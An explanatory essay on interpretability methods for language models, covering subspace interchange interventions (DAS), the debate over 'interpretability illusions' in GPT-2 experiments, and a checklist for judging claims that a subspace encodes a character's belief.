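|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First entry | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third entry | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Mixed direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| First and second entries together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The first entries differ by 4, so the mixed swap adds 2 to each of the first two entries. The output is then $0 \times 3 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$. From the output alone, an experimenter could not tell swapping along the mixed direction from swapping the third entry, even though the mixed swap leaves the third entry at its original value of 1.

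### Name position in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this task. At the last token, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the name that appears only once.

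The counterfactual text swapped the names in the first sentence, so copying the position signal should change the answer to John. The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside layer 8's MLP. The MLP lies between the heads that write the signal and those that read it, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

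The main measure was the fractional decrease in logit difference. If $d$ is the logit for Mary minus the logit for John before the swap, and $d'$ is the same difference afterwards, then:

$$\text{decrease} = 1 - \frac{d'}{d}$$

A score of 0% means the swap had no effect, 100% means it made the two names equally likely, and anything higher means John is now the more likely of the two. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which John is the model's top prediction.

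| Activations swapped | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP, whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
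| Residual stream, unread part alone | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

An MLP can contain many disconnected directions. This one expands the 768 numbers in the residual stream to 3,072, transforms them, and compresses them back to 768 with an output matrix. That matrix has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes confined to it cannot affect anything later. Most of the learned direction's effect depended on its component in this null space, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer.

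The residual stream after layer 8 has no exact null space, because the later heads together can read all of it. Makelov and colleagues instead removed the part of the learned direction that the three main name-moving heads cannot read, which made little difference. The learned direction was also close to the direction that most affects those heads' attention, with a cosine of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the heads known to supply the position signal wrote different values along the learned direction for the two name orders. The researchers therefore consider this direction faithful to the network's computation.

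They tested whether the MLP result came from using too few directions. A 100-dimensional subspace did slightly better, with a 62% decrease and 13% accuracy, but these figures fell to 17% and 2% when they separated the disconnected parts from the rest. They also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about names, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was larger than with the real MLP.

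The random-weights result suggests that the effect depends on where the MLP is. If one component writes a signal to the residual stream and a later one reads it, every MLP between them receives the signal as input. Each MLP's hidden activations will probably vary with the signal, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction, including the one the later component reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect false directions in most such MLPs.

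Alternatively, the MLP may contain two real signals that cancel out. In the toy network, swapping along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the hidden state (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, so this direction lowers the output by as much as the mixed direction raises it. Makelov and colleagues cannot rule out cancellation in any particular layer, but they think it unlikely that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain two strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

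### Changing facts

In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used GPT2-XL, a larger version of the model. They trained a direction in an MLP so that copying the activation along it from a prompt about the Colosseum would make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They did this for 40 pairs of facts and many layers. The learned directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or swapped the whole MLP activation.

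This may explain why one method of editing facts in language models works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, as other researchers had found. The method makes a small change to a single MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that from layer 20 to layer 35, a change along one direction closely imitates these edits, and that the imitation depends almost entirely on the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a new route, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

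### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team behind DAS, accepted in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these directions exist but rejected the word "illusion".

Their main objection is that the removal test also rejects directions that Makelov and colleagues accept. In the toy network, the accepted direction is the third entry, $(0, 0, 1)$. The null space of the output weights contains every direction at right angles to $(0, 2, 1)$, so the accepted direction splits into a null part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a readable part, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping along the full direction gives 5, but Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along the readable part gives only 1.8, so the test classes the accepted direction as an illusion too.

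They see this as a general problem. A layer's activations vary over some region of the space as the inputs change, and there is no reason to expect that region to avoid the next layer's null space, so a faithful representation will usually have a component there. The toy network can also be described as computing $x - x + x$, where it copies the input in two ways and the mixed direction carries one of the copies. Both descriptions fit the network's behaviour, and which one looks natural depends on the choice of axes.

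Wu and colleagues also criticised the experiments:

- **Accuracy.** GPT-2 Small gets about 92% of these completions right, so they regard 4.2% interchange accuracy as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.
- **The metric.** A large decrease in logit difference need not change behaviour. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the decrease is about 50%, but the model still gives the same answer.
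- **Activation plots.** Makelov and colleagues supported their account by showing that activations differed more along the disconnected part than along the readable part. Wu and colleagues reply that such differences are correlations and cannot establish what causes the output.
- **Training on one pair.** Each factual-recall direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. It could therefore fit a trivial causal model that always returns the counterfactual answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

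They add that they would regard convincing cases of this effect, if researchers found any, as evidence of hidden causal structure in the network.

### Which objections hold

The figure of 1.8 depends on a choice about length. The formula for a subspace swap assumes that the direction has length 1, but the readable part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ is shorter. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, the result changes:

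| Direction in the toy network | Full swap | Null part removed, not rescaled | Null part removed, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third entry (accepted) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Mixed direction (rejected) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

According to Wu and colleagues, the original code does rescale the parts, and they suggest in a footnote that this makes the drop larger. In the toy network, rescaling removes the drop entirely. Their broader point still holds, because the removal test cannot separate the two directions with or without rescaling. The network has one output, so it has only one readable direction, $(0, 2, 1)$, and removing the null part from any other direction leaves just that. The readable direction isn't dormant either, since the third entry varies with the input.

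GPT-2's MLP has 768 readable dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions there. A direction along the actual difference between two runs passes the rescaled test, because its readable part contains everything in that difference that the output matrix can pass on. The learned MLP direction failed because its readable part hardly varied. Swapping the whole layer supports the same conclusion and requires no choice of length or axes. If the MLP were passing the position signal to later layers, copying its entire state should have moved the answer towards John, but the answer moved slightly the other way.

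The objection about accuracy is partly fair, since nobody who judged subspaces by interchange accuracy would have mistaken 4.2% for a discovery. But the example with 0.505 does not resemble the experiment. Before the patch, GPT-2 favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 (a logit difference of 3.5), and a 46.7% decrease in that difference would cut the odds to about 6 to 1. That is a large effect for one layer, even if it rarely changes the top answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such contributions together would change it.

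Wu and colleagues are also right that the factual-recall experiment provides little evidence about DAS when researchers train it on many examples and test it on new ones. The name-position experiment does not have this problem, since its test set used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The rest of the dispute is about what a successful swap should show. The MLP direction is a correct, if weak, example of a direction in the layer that can control the answer. But the whole-layer result is strong evidence against the claim that the network uses the layer to carry name position. Claims about where a model represents belief are usually claims about what the network uses to carry that information.

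The two sides later came closer to agreeing. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with Atticus Geiger, who had co-written the reply. The new abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches to subspace interventions".

### When a part does more than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, returned to the comparison with a whole-vector swap. Let $\Delta = h_c - h_o$ be the difference between the two runs, and let $w$ describe how strongly the output responds to each entry of the vector. For small changes, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the output by:

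$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of swapping the whole vector. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. The largest possible effect of a single direction is:

$$e_{\max} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

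In the toy network, $w = (0, 2, 1)$ and $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$, so swapping the whole vector adds 4 to the output, but patching along the best single direction adds about 8.3. A search that only rewarded higher output would therefore raise the output from 1 to about 9.3, while the counterfactual run produces 5. The usual DAS loss has a similar tendency because it keeps rewarding higher probability for the predicted answer.

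Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this at 18,221 places in the residual streams of six models with up to a billion parameters. The tasks included grammar, sentiment and factual recall. At 16,489 places, patching the DAS subspace had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole vector. At 4,300 places, the subspace patch changed the output even though patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the change that replacing the entire input would cause.

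Swapping a learned direction sometimes had a much larger effect than swapping the whole vector. In the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", swapping the whole vector at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about a tenth of the full change in sentiment, while swapping only the learned direction produced 86%. With all later attention weights held at their original values, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%. The swap had worked mostly by making later tokens attend more to the verb, which the network did not otherwise do on these texts.

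They then changed only the training objective, training DAS to match the whole vector's effect instead of favouring the counterfactual answer, and most of the excess disappeared.

These results complicate the contrast between the MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2 Small. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues accept also has a larger effect than the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%). The whole vector has a large effect of its own and the other checks support the direction, so the extra 17 points do not make it false, but they are not evidence that it isolates name position more cleanly. Comparing effect sizes can also miss a false direction, as in the toy network, where the mixed direction and the whole vector both give exactly 5.

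### Joining two real features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a false variable can arise without a disconnected direction. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the network may use them for unrelated purposes. A search can link the two so that a difference along the first produces a change along the second.

Their clearest example uses an invented grammatical rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the man is" and "the woman are". Pythia-1b does not follow this rule, but its activations distinguish the subject's gender, and changing them in another way can make a plural verb more likely. The researchers learned a swap in the residual stream at the subject's last token that made verb number follow gender on held-out sentences.

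They found a more plausible false variable in Llama-3.1-8B, for the carried digit in two-digit addition, where ordinary DAS had done poorly. Their swap could add or remove a carried 1, but deleting the two directions it used lowered accuracy on normal addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random directions left accuracy at 99.1% on average. The model might have compensated for the deletion, but the result suggests that it does not use this subspace to add.

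Both swaps used a map slightly more flexible than the rotation in DAS. The rotation succeeded less consistently at the grammar task. Sutter and colleagues prove that plain rotations can also produce such features, though under stricter conditions. They consider the effect that Makelov and colleagues described to be a special case.

### How a false belief direction could arise

Suppose a text says that Anna believes the cup is blue when it is actually red. At the last token of the question, attention heads write a frame signal into the residual stream, +1 if the question is about Anna's belief and −1 if it is about reality. A later layer outputs the believed colour if the signal is positive and the real colour if it is negative.

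Between them is an MLP that plays no part in the choice. Since it reads the residual stream, one of its hidden directions has the value 1 for belief questions and −1 for reality questions, but nothing reads that direction. Another hidden direction is always 0 on normal texts. If it had some other value $b$, it would add $2b$ to the frame signal. An experimenter now takes a question about Anna's belief and copies in MLP activations from a question about reality:

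| Intervention | MLP state | Frame signal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | Blue |
| Swap the mixed direction | (0, −1) | −1 | Red |
| Swap the dormant part alone | (1, 0) | 1 | Blue |
| Swap the whole MLP state | (−1, 0) | 1 | Blue |
| Set the mixed direction to zero | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | Undecided |
| Set both parts to zero | (0, 0) | 1 | Blue |

DAS could find the mixed direction, and swapping it would turn belief answers into reality answers with 100% interchange accuracy, which the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small did not reach. The swap would probably also work for new names and colours and easily outperform random directions, because the frame signal is real and the MLP varies with it. Concluding that this MLP selects the frame would still be a mistake.

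Deleting the mixed direction is a poor check because setting it to zero also moves the dormant part, which disrupts the answer even though the MLP is irrelevant. Sutter and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting the separating and steering directions together. Steele and colleagues found that removing the router's directions disrupted the corresponding answers. For the same reason, this finding shows only that changing those directions affects the answers, not that the network normally uses them to choose the frame.

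### Why the residual stream is safer but not safe

In this example, the real frame signal bypasses the MLP but not the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier layers have written at that token. Swapping the whole residual vector after the MLP would change the frame signal from 1 to −1 and the answer from blue to red. A search there can find the real signal, so it is less likely to construct a false one. This is why Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream.

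*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. As a second safeguard, it chooses subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible, without regard to how much a swap changes the answer. In the toy network, the mixed direction and its opposite always rise and fall together, so a search for independent subspaces would not separate them.

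Searching for a subspace whose patch produces the predicted answer can yield a spurious belief variable in the residual stream. Suppose Anna and Ben paint a cup different colours, one after the other, and Carol sees only one of them do it. A model that always names the latest colour might still have one direction that distinguishes "Carol sees Anna" from "Carol sees Ben", and another that pushes its answer towards the earlier colour. A patch that combines these directions would make the model's answers follow what Carol saw, as a belief-tracking algorithm predicts, even though the model ignores this information when it answers normally.

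### Comparisons that expose a false direction

The most useful comparison is a whole-vector swap at the same token and layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting its effect beside the effect of patching each learned direction, and also reporting the latter with attention held fixed. If swapping the whole vector has no effect, an effect from patching a learned direction is not evidence that the network uses that token and layer.

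This comparison is fair only if the two texts differ in the right way, because swapping a whole vector also transfers any other difference between them, as it did in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. For a frame variable, the original question could ask for the cup's real colour, and the counterfactual question could ask what colour Anna believes the same cup is, in a text with different colours. If the last token already holds the frame but not yet the answer word, swapping its whole vector should make the model answer with the colour Anna believes the cup is in the original text.

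A whole-vector swap can also fail because two real signals cancel each other out or because another token holds a copy of the information. Tanyel and Ayvaz partly account for such copies by also swapping the vector together with one other part of the sentence.

The lookback experiments by Prakash and colleagues hold up well by this standard, because swapping whole vectors and swapping learned subspaces gave results that agreed. The network's own activations were enough to produce the effect, and the subspace search only narrowed down which part of them mattered. The evidence for Steele and colleagues' router depends more on subspaces that DAS trained to produce the predicted colour, so a matched whole-vector swap would be especially useful there.

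Researchers can also check what writes to a direction and what reads from it, as Makelov and colleagues did for name position. If a direction supposedly selects Anna's belief, they would look for earlier components that write different values to it when the question changes from reality to belief. They would then test whether the heads that fetch "blue" depend on those values in an ordinary run. The false MLP direction in the example would fail this check because its readable part stays at zero until the experimenter makes the swap.

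## Other reasons a high score can mislead, and a check for each

Comparing a learned subspace with a whole-vector swap detects many directions that change the answer through a pathway the network does not normally use. But a subspace can pass that comparison and still encode something other than a belief. A high IIA can also come from an overly flexible search, internal states that no text would produce, or a lucky choice of stories.

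### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS only rotates the activation space before it swaps some of the directions. The theory of causal abstraction does not require this restriction. It allows any reversible map $\phi$ from the activations to a new set of coordinates. The experimenter swaps some of these coordinates and then converts the result back:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big((I-D)\,\phi(h_o) + D\,\phi(h_c)\big)$$

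The matrix $D$ picks out the coordinates to swap. If $\phi$ is a rotation, this is the ordinary subspace swap.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible map, any algorithm matches any network perfectly under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
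3. At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

They argue that these conditions are reasonable in practice, though the third can fail in theory. The result depends largely on the second condition, that the activations identify the whole input. This lets $\phi$ compute any variable of the algorithm from the activations and give it its own coordinate. A swap then usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces. Nothing constrains where $\phi^{-1}$ sends that combination, so it can go to activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. In effect, the map contains a table of the algorithm's answers. A network that answered belief questions by some shortcut could therefore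 match a belief-tracking algorithm perfectly.

The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, so the researchers tried to learn one, using a reversible neural network as $\phi$. They began with the task on which Geiger and colleagues had first tested DAS, comparing two pairs of objects. Linear maps scored much lower in the model's third layer than in its first, which seemed to indicate where the model held the intermediate results. This difference disappeared when they used the reversible network. The most flexible version of $\phi$ also scored over 80% on a model with random weights.

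They then used the name-completion task from the GPT-2 experiments on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The flexible map reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. These models fail the fifth condition, but IIA doesn't reflect that failure because it counts only runs with a swap, where the map itself can supply the answer. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly before and after that point. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and were nearly perfect only at the end of training.

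Restricting the map to linear subspaces makes a high score harder to get from a network that lacks the variable, because a rotation cannot store a table of answers. Steele and colleagues kept their subspaces linear for this reason. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. A linear direction can also combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. And a linear search may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, so a low score does not show that the variable is absent. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more convincing but say they cannot justify that preference formally.

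### Untrained networks, new names and flipped labels

Repeating the search on a network with the same architecture but random weights helps measure how much the search itself contributes. Such a network cannot track beliefs, so its score is a floor for the method. Beating this floor is not very difficult, however, because an untrained network also lacks most of the other things a trained one represents. A trained model that fails the task, such as a small one that names the last colour in the text, would be a harder comparison. If DAS found an equally good "belief" subspace there, the subspace in the larger model would be much less interesting.

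Another check is to test on names that were not used in training. When Sutter and colleagues did this with the flexible map, its accuracy was low, so its earlier success had depended on the particular names. The same check can expose overfitting in a linear search.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, studied why people accept "I know what she looked down and saw" more readily than "I know what he hates art and loves", and whether language models show the same pattern. At each word and layer, they used DAS to learn one direction from the sentence pairs and, as a control, another from the same pairs with the labels flipped. They reported the difference between the two scores, averaged over five training runs. If DAS fits the flipped labels just as well, the difference is close to zero, and its success shows only that the activations separate the two kinds of sentence.

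Boguraev and Mahowald also tested whether the direction explained more than the phrases it was trained on. They trained it on phrases that people and models found clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable, then measured where all 33 of their phrases fell along it. The positions correlated strongly with how readily the model accepted each phrase, including the borderline ones. A direction that only separated the two extremes might not have ordered the phrases in between. But they could not rule out that the direction tracked a simpler property, such as whether the first verb takes an object.

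### Internal states that no text produces

A subspace swap combines part of one vector with the rest of another, and the network may never produce the result on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that this happens easily in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. They proved that some swaps will leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinates. In language models, they found that Boundless DAS and two other common methods produced vectors that differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural vectors differ from each other.

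This divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers respond as they would to a natural state. For example, if a later layer depends only on whether a number is positive, changing it from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs with the rest of that vector. The divergence is a problem when an unnatural state activates a normally inactive part of the network, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. Their example is a circuit with three units, each of which outputs zero if its total input is negative. If the three outputs add up to more than zero, the circuit assigns the input to class A. The intervention adds the average difference between classes A and B to inputs from class B.

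| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions change the answer to A, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. An experimenter who looked only at answers would count both as successes.

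Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. This cancels the change in the first case, and they take that as confirmation that the divergence caused the change. But it also cancels the change in the second case, where an ordinary unit produced the answer, because an equal mixture of the two class-A states has a sum of exactly 0 and the circuit does not assign it to class A. So closeness to an average of natural states is an imperfect test of whether a state is natural.

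A hidden pathway may also affect the output only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, a context signal of 0.8 moves the altered state in the first case into a third class, although it would never do so in a normal run. An experimenter who asked only one question after each belief swap could miss such an effect.

How much divergence matters depends on the claim. Researchers need to show that the altered state is natural if they claim that the network normally uses certain directions to answer about Anna, because a hidden pathway would produce the same result, but not if they claim only that those directions can change the answer. Copying a whole vector from a real run avoids the problem at that token, though the vector may still be inconsistent with the activations at other tokens.

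Experimenters can also train DAS to stay closer to natural states. Grant and colleagues penalise the distance between the altered vector and an average of natural vectors that have the intended values. If a swap should change Anna's belief to green and leave the cup red, the target would be the average vector from ordinary texts in which Anna believes the cup is green but it is red. In the earlier Boundless DAS experiment with Alpaca, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. On artificial data, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. The resulting subspaces also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

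### Deleting the subspace from an ordinary run

Another check is to run the network on a single text and delete the part of the vector that lies in the subspace:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h$$

No second run supplies anything here, so if the answer changes, the change cannot come from a value copied in from elsewhere. Steele and colleagues did this with the router, the subspace at the end of the question that selects between a character's belief and reality. The table shows accuracy before and after they deleted the matching router:

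| Model | Questions about belief | Questions about reality |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.956 → 0.000 | 1.000 → 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 → 0.00 | 0.77 → 0.02 |

Deleting the router for the wrong position, or a random eight-dimensional subspace, had an effect of less than 0.01 in OLMo-2 and a small effect in Qwen. The fall to zero shows that the models switched to the colour from the other frame. If they had only lost the ability to tell the two colours apart, they would still have picked the right one about half the time.

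Deletion shows that the answer depends on the subspace, but not what the subspace contains. Accuracy would also fall if the model relied on those directions for the frame, the character's name or the fact that the question asks for a colour. The fall is only limited evidence that the model uses the subspace, because deleting a direction that mixes a disconnected part with a dormant one also disturbs the answer.

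It is also slightly puzzling that deleting the frame information changed answers about reality to the believed colour, since these models usually give the real colour when a question does not specify a frame. One possible explanation is that zero is not a neutral value. Suppose a direction has the value 2 for belief questions and 6 for reality questions, and the network gives the real colour if the value is above 4. Setting the value to zero would then strongly signal belief. Replacing it with its average over both kinds of question, here 4, would be a fairer way to delete the information and would keep the state closer to natural ones.

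### Swaps that move something other than belief

A network may really use a subspace that the experimenter has misdescribed. In belief experiments, several simpler variables can produce the predicted answer:

| What the swap may carry | Why it could pass as belief | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The colour word | The predicted answer is the copied colour | Copy from a text with a different colour |
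| Position in the text | The believed colour always comes first | Put the clauses in random order |
| Answer format | The answer changes from "unknown" to a drink | Ask a question whose answer should stay "unknown" |
| Wording of the question | Every training question uses "believes" | Test other verbs |

The third row applies to the visibility experiments on CausalToM, in which Prakash and colleagues changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink that Bob would have seen Carla pour. Perhaps the copied activations carried only a signal to name a drink instead of answering "unknown". The question still mentions the cup, so the model could find "coffee" from the cup alone. To test this, an experimenter could make the same swap but ask about a character who does not appear in the story. The answer should remain "unknown" if the swap changed only what Bob can see, but would probably become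 a drink if the swap carried a signal to name one.

The fourth possibility is unlikely for Steele and colleagues' router in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced". In that test, the copied text's own colour appeared in at most 1.4% of answers.

Cross-transfer can expose other mistakes if the experimenter states in advance where it should be high, such as in predictions of Anna's actions, and where it should be low, such as for Ben's belief.

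Testing answers that should stay the same is just as important as testing those that should change. In a preservation control, Steele and colleagues copied the router's state for belief into a question that already asked about belief. If the subspace contains only a choice of frame, this should do nothing, since the question already has the right frame. In Qwen, it disrupted some answers. The router met their stricter standard, which includes this control, in only three of five training runs on Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-7B, the preservation score was 0.667, compared with 0.633 for a random subspace, so the test could not show whether the router preserved the answers.

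Steele and colleagues attribute the failure in Qwen to copied states that are slightly unnatural for questions with an explicit frame, and they treat it as a limitation of the technique. They may be right, but we would also expect this failure if the subspace carried something besides the frame, such as information about the other text's object. The failure weakens the claim that the subspace only switches between frames, but the main result still holds because the swap reliably selected the right colour from the original text.

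### Finding the inputs where a hypothesis fails

An average score does not show whether failures are scattered or concentrated in one kind of text. Suppose 90% of stories belong to one group and 10% to another, and a swap works within each group but never between them. If the pairs are drawn at random, the IIA will be $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Random failures in 18% of pairs would give the same score, but only the between-group failures suggest that the causal model lacks a variable.

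Li and colleagues developed a method for finding such groups, which they tested on the logic task "($p$ and $q$) or $r$":

1. Keep only inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a location that partly matches the hypothesis.
3. Swap activations between inputs in both directions, link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links are present.
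4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The fourth step is essential because any hypothesis will score well on inputs that were selected because they confirmed it. If a classifier can identify the group from properties of new inputs, the division is more likely to be real.

For the location that scored about 0.78 in the logic task, the method split the inputs by whether "$p$ and $q$" was true. Swaps worked well within each group but poorly between them, so Li and colleagues added "$p$ and $q$" to the causal model as a separate variable. DAS then found a location that matched it almost perfectly. Repeating the procedure on another location that matched this variable less well showed that $p$ was also missing from the causal model.

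A high score within a group can still mislead. When "$p$ and $q$" is true, the final answer is true regardless of $r$, so swaps between inputs in that group should never change the answer. A location with no effect on the answer would therefore score perfectly. Each group needs enough pairs for which the predicted answer differs from the original one.

In belief stories, the groups might depend on which character acts first, or on whether the believed colour comes before the real one. A quicker check is to plot the swap's effect on each item. Steele and colleagues did this for their value-slot swaps and found one broad spread of effects, with no separate group of failures hidden by the average.

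### Repeated searches, item samples and thresholds

Two searches on the same network can give different results even if the network has only one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in circuits, sets of connections between a network's components that are sufficient for most of its performance on a task. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, varying how common the tokens were. Circuits differed between rare and common tokens, and also between repeated searches under the same conditions. But connections found for one frequency range generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

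They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, then removed components to confirm that the two rules relied on different parts of the network. The method correctly found separate mechanisms. Without a positive control like this, failing to find a difference could mean that the test was too weak.

Prakash and colleagues found different subspaces for the answer's ordering ID in CausalToM and BigToM. Testing whether the model stores the ID differently in the two datasets would require comparing repeated searches within each dataset and trying each subspace on the other dataset. The evidence for separate belief and reality routers is stronger on this point because Steele and colleagues tried each router on the other's task. Over five training runs on Qwen2.5-7B, cross-transfer was 0.06 in one direction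 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.11) and 0.08 in the other (0.02 to 0.16).

The choice of stories can matter as much as the training run. The 7B Qwen models met the accuracy requirements on only one of five story samples, so reporting that sample alone would overstate how reliably they do the task. The value-slot result was more stable, with cross-transfer between 0.81 and 0.92 across all five samples, and between 0.89 and 0.96 in the 14B model.

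A threshold is a fair test only if the researchers set it before seeing the results. Steele and colleagues already had their first Qwen results when they set the limit of 0.30 for separate routers, so it is a weak test for Qwen. It is a fair test for Mistral and OLMo-2, which both had cross-transfer of at most 0.01, well below the limit.

### Looking for heads that read the subspace

If a network uses a subspace, later components must respond to it. For a pointer, those components should be attention heads whose queries depend on it. Prakash and colleagues looked for such heads in Llama-3-70B-Instruct by comparing the model's weights with the subspace they had found for the answer pointer. For head $i$, let $\tilde{Q}_i$ be its query weights after normalisation, and let the $k$ columns of $S$ be the directions in the subspace. The score is:

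$$a_i = \|\tilde{Q}_i S\|_F$$

This is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\tilde{Q}_i S$. It is large if changes within the subspace strongly affect the head's query. The later layers scored highest, which is consistent with the swap results locating the answer lookback between layers 52 and 56. Prakash and colleagues made the same comparison between the heads' value weights, which determine what a head copies, and the subspace that holds the answer word. Again, the best matches were mainly in later layers.

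Agreement between weights and swaps is useful because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. The weights do not depend on any choice of story pairs, but they show only what a head could respond to, not what it does on a particular text. Some alignment will also occur by chance, so a head's score needs comparing with that of a random subspace, which is typically about $\sqrt{k}/8$ in a model with 64 heads and 8,192-dimensional vectors. A stronger test would delete the subspace only from the input to the best-matching heads' queries during an ordinary run. If those heads carry out the lookup, they should attend less to the right drink and the model should make more mistakes.

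### Checks for judging a published claim

A reader who wants to judge a claim that some subspace represents a character's belief could ask these questions in order:

1. How does the score compare with no swap, several random subspaces and a whole-vector swap at the same place?
2. Is the map linear, and does the same search fail on an untrained network or with flipped labels?
3. Does the subspace work with new names, new wordings and new story templates?
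4. Do the answers that should stay the same survive the swap?
5. Does deleting the subspace from an ordinary run change the relevant answers, while deleting a random one does not?
6. Do the failures cluster in one kind of story?
7. Does the result hold across training runs and item samples, with thresholds set in advance?
8. Have the researchers found components that write to the subspace and heads that read from it?
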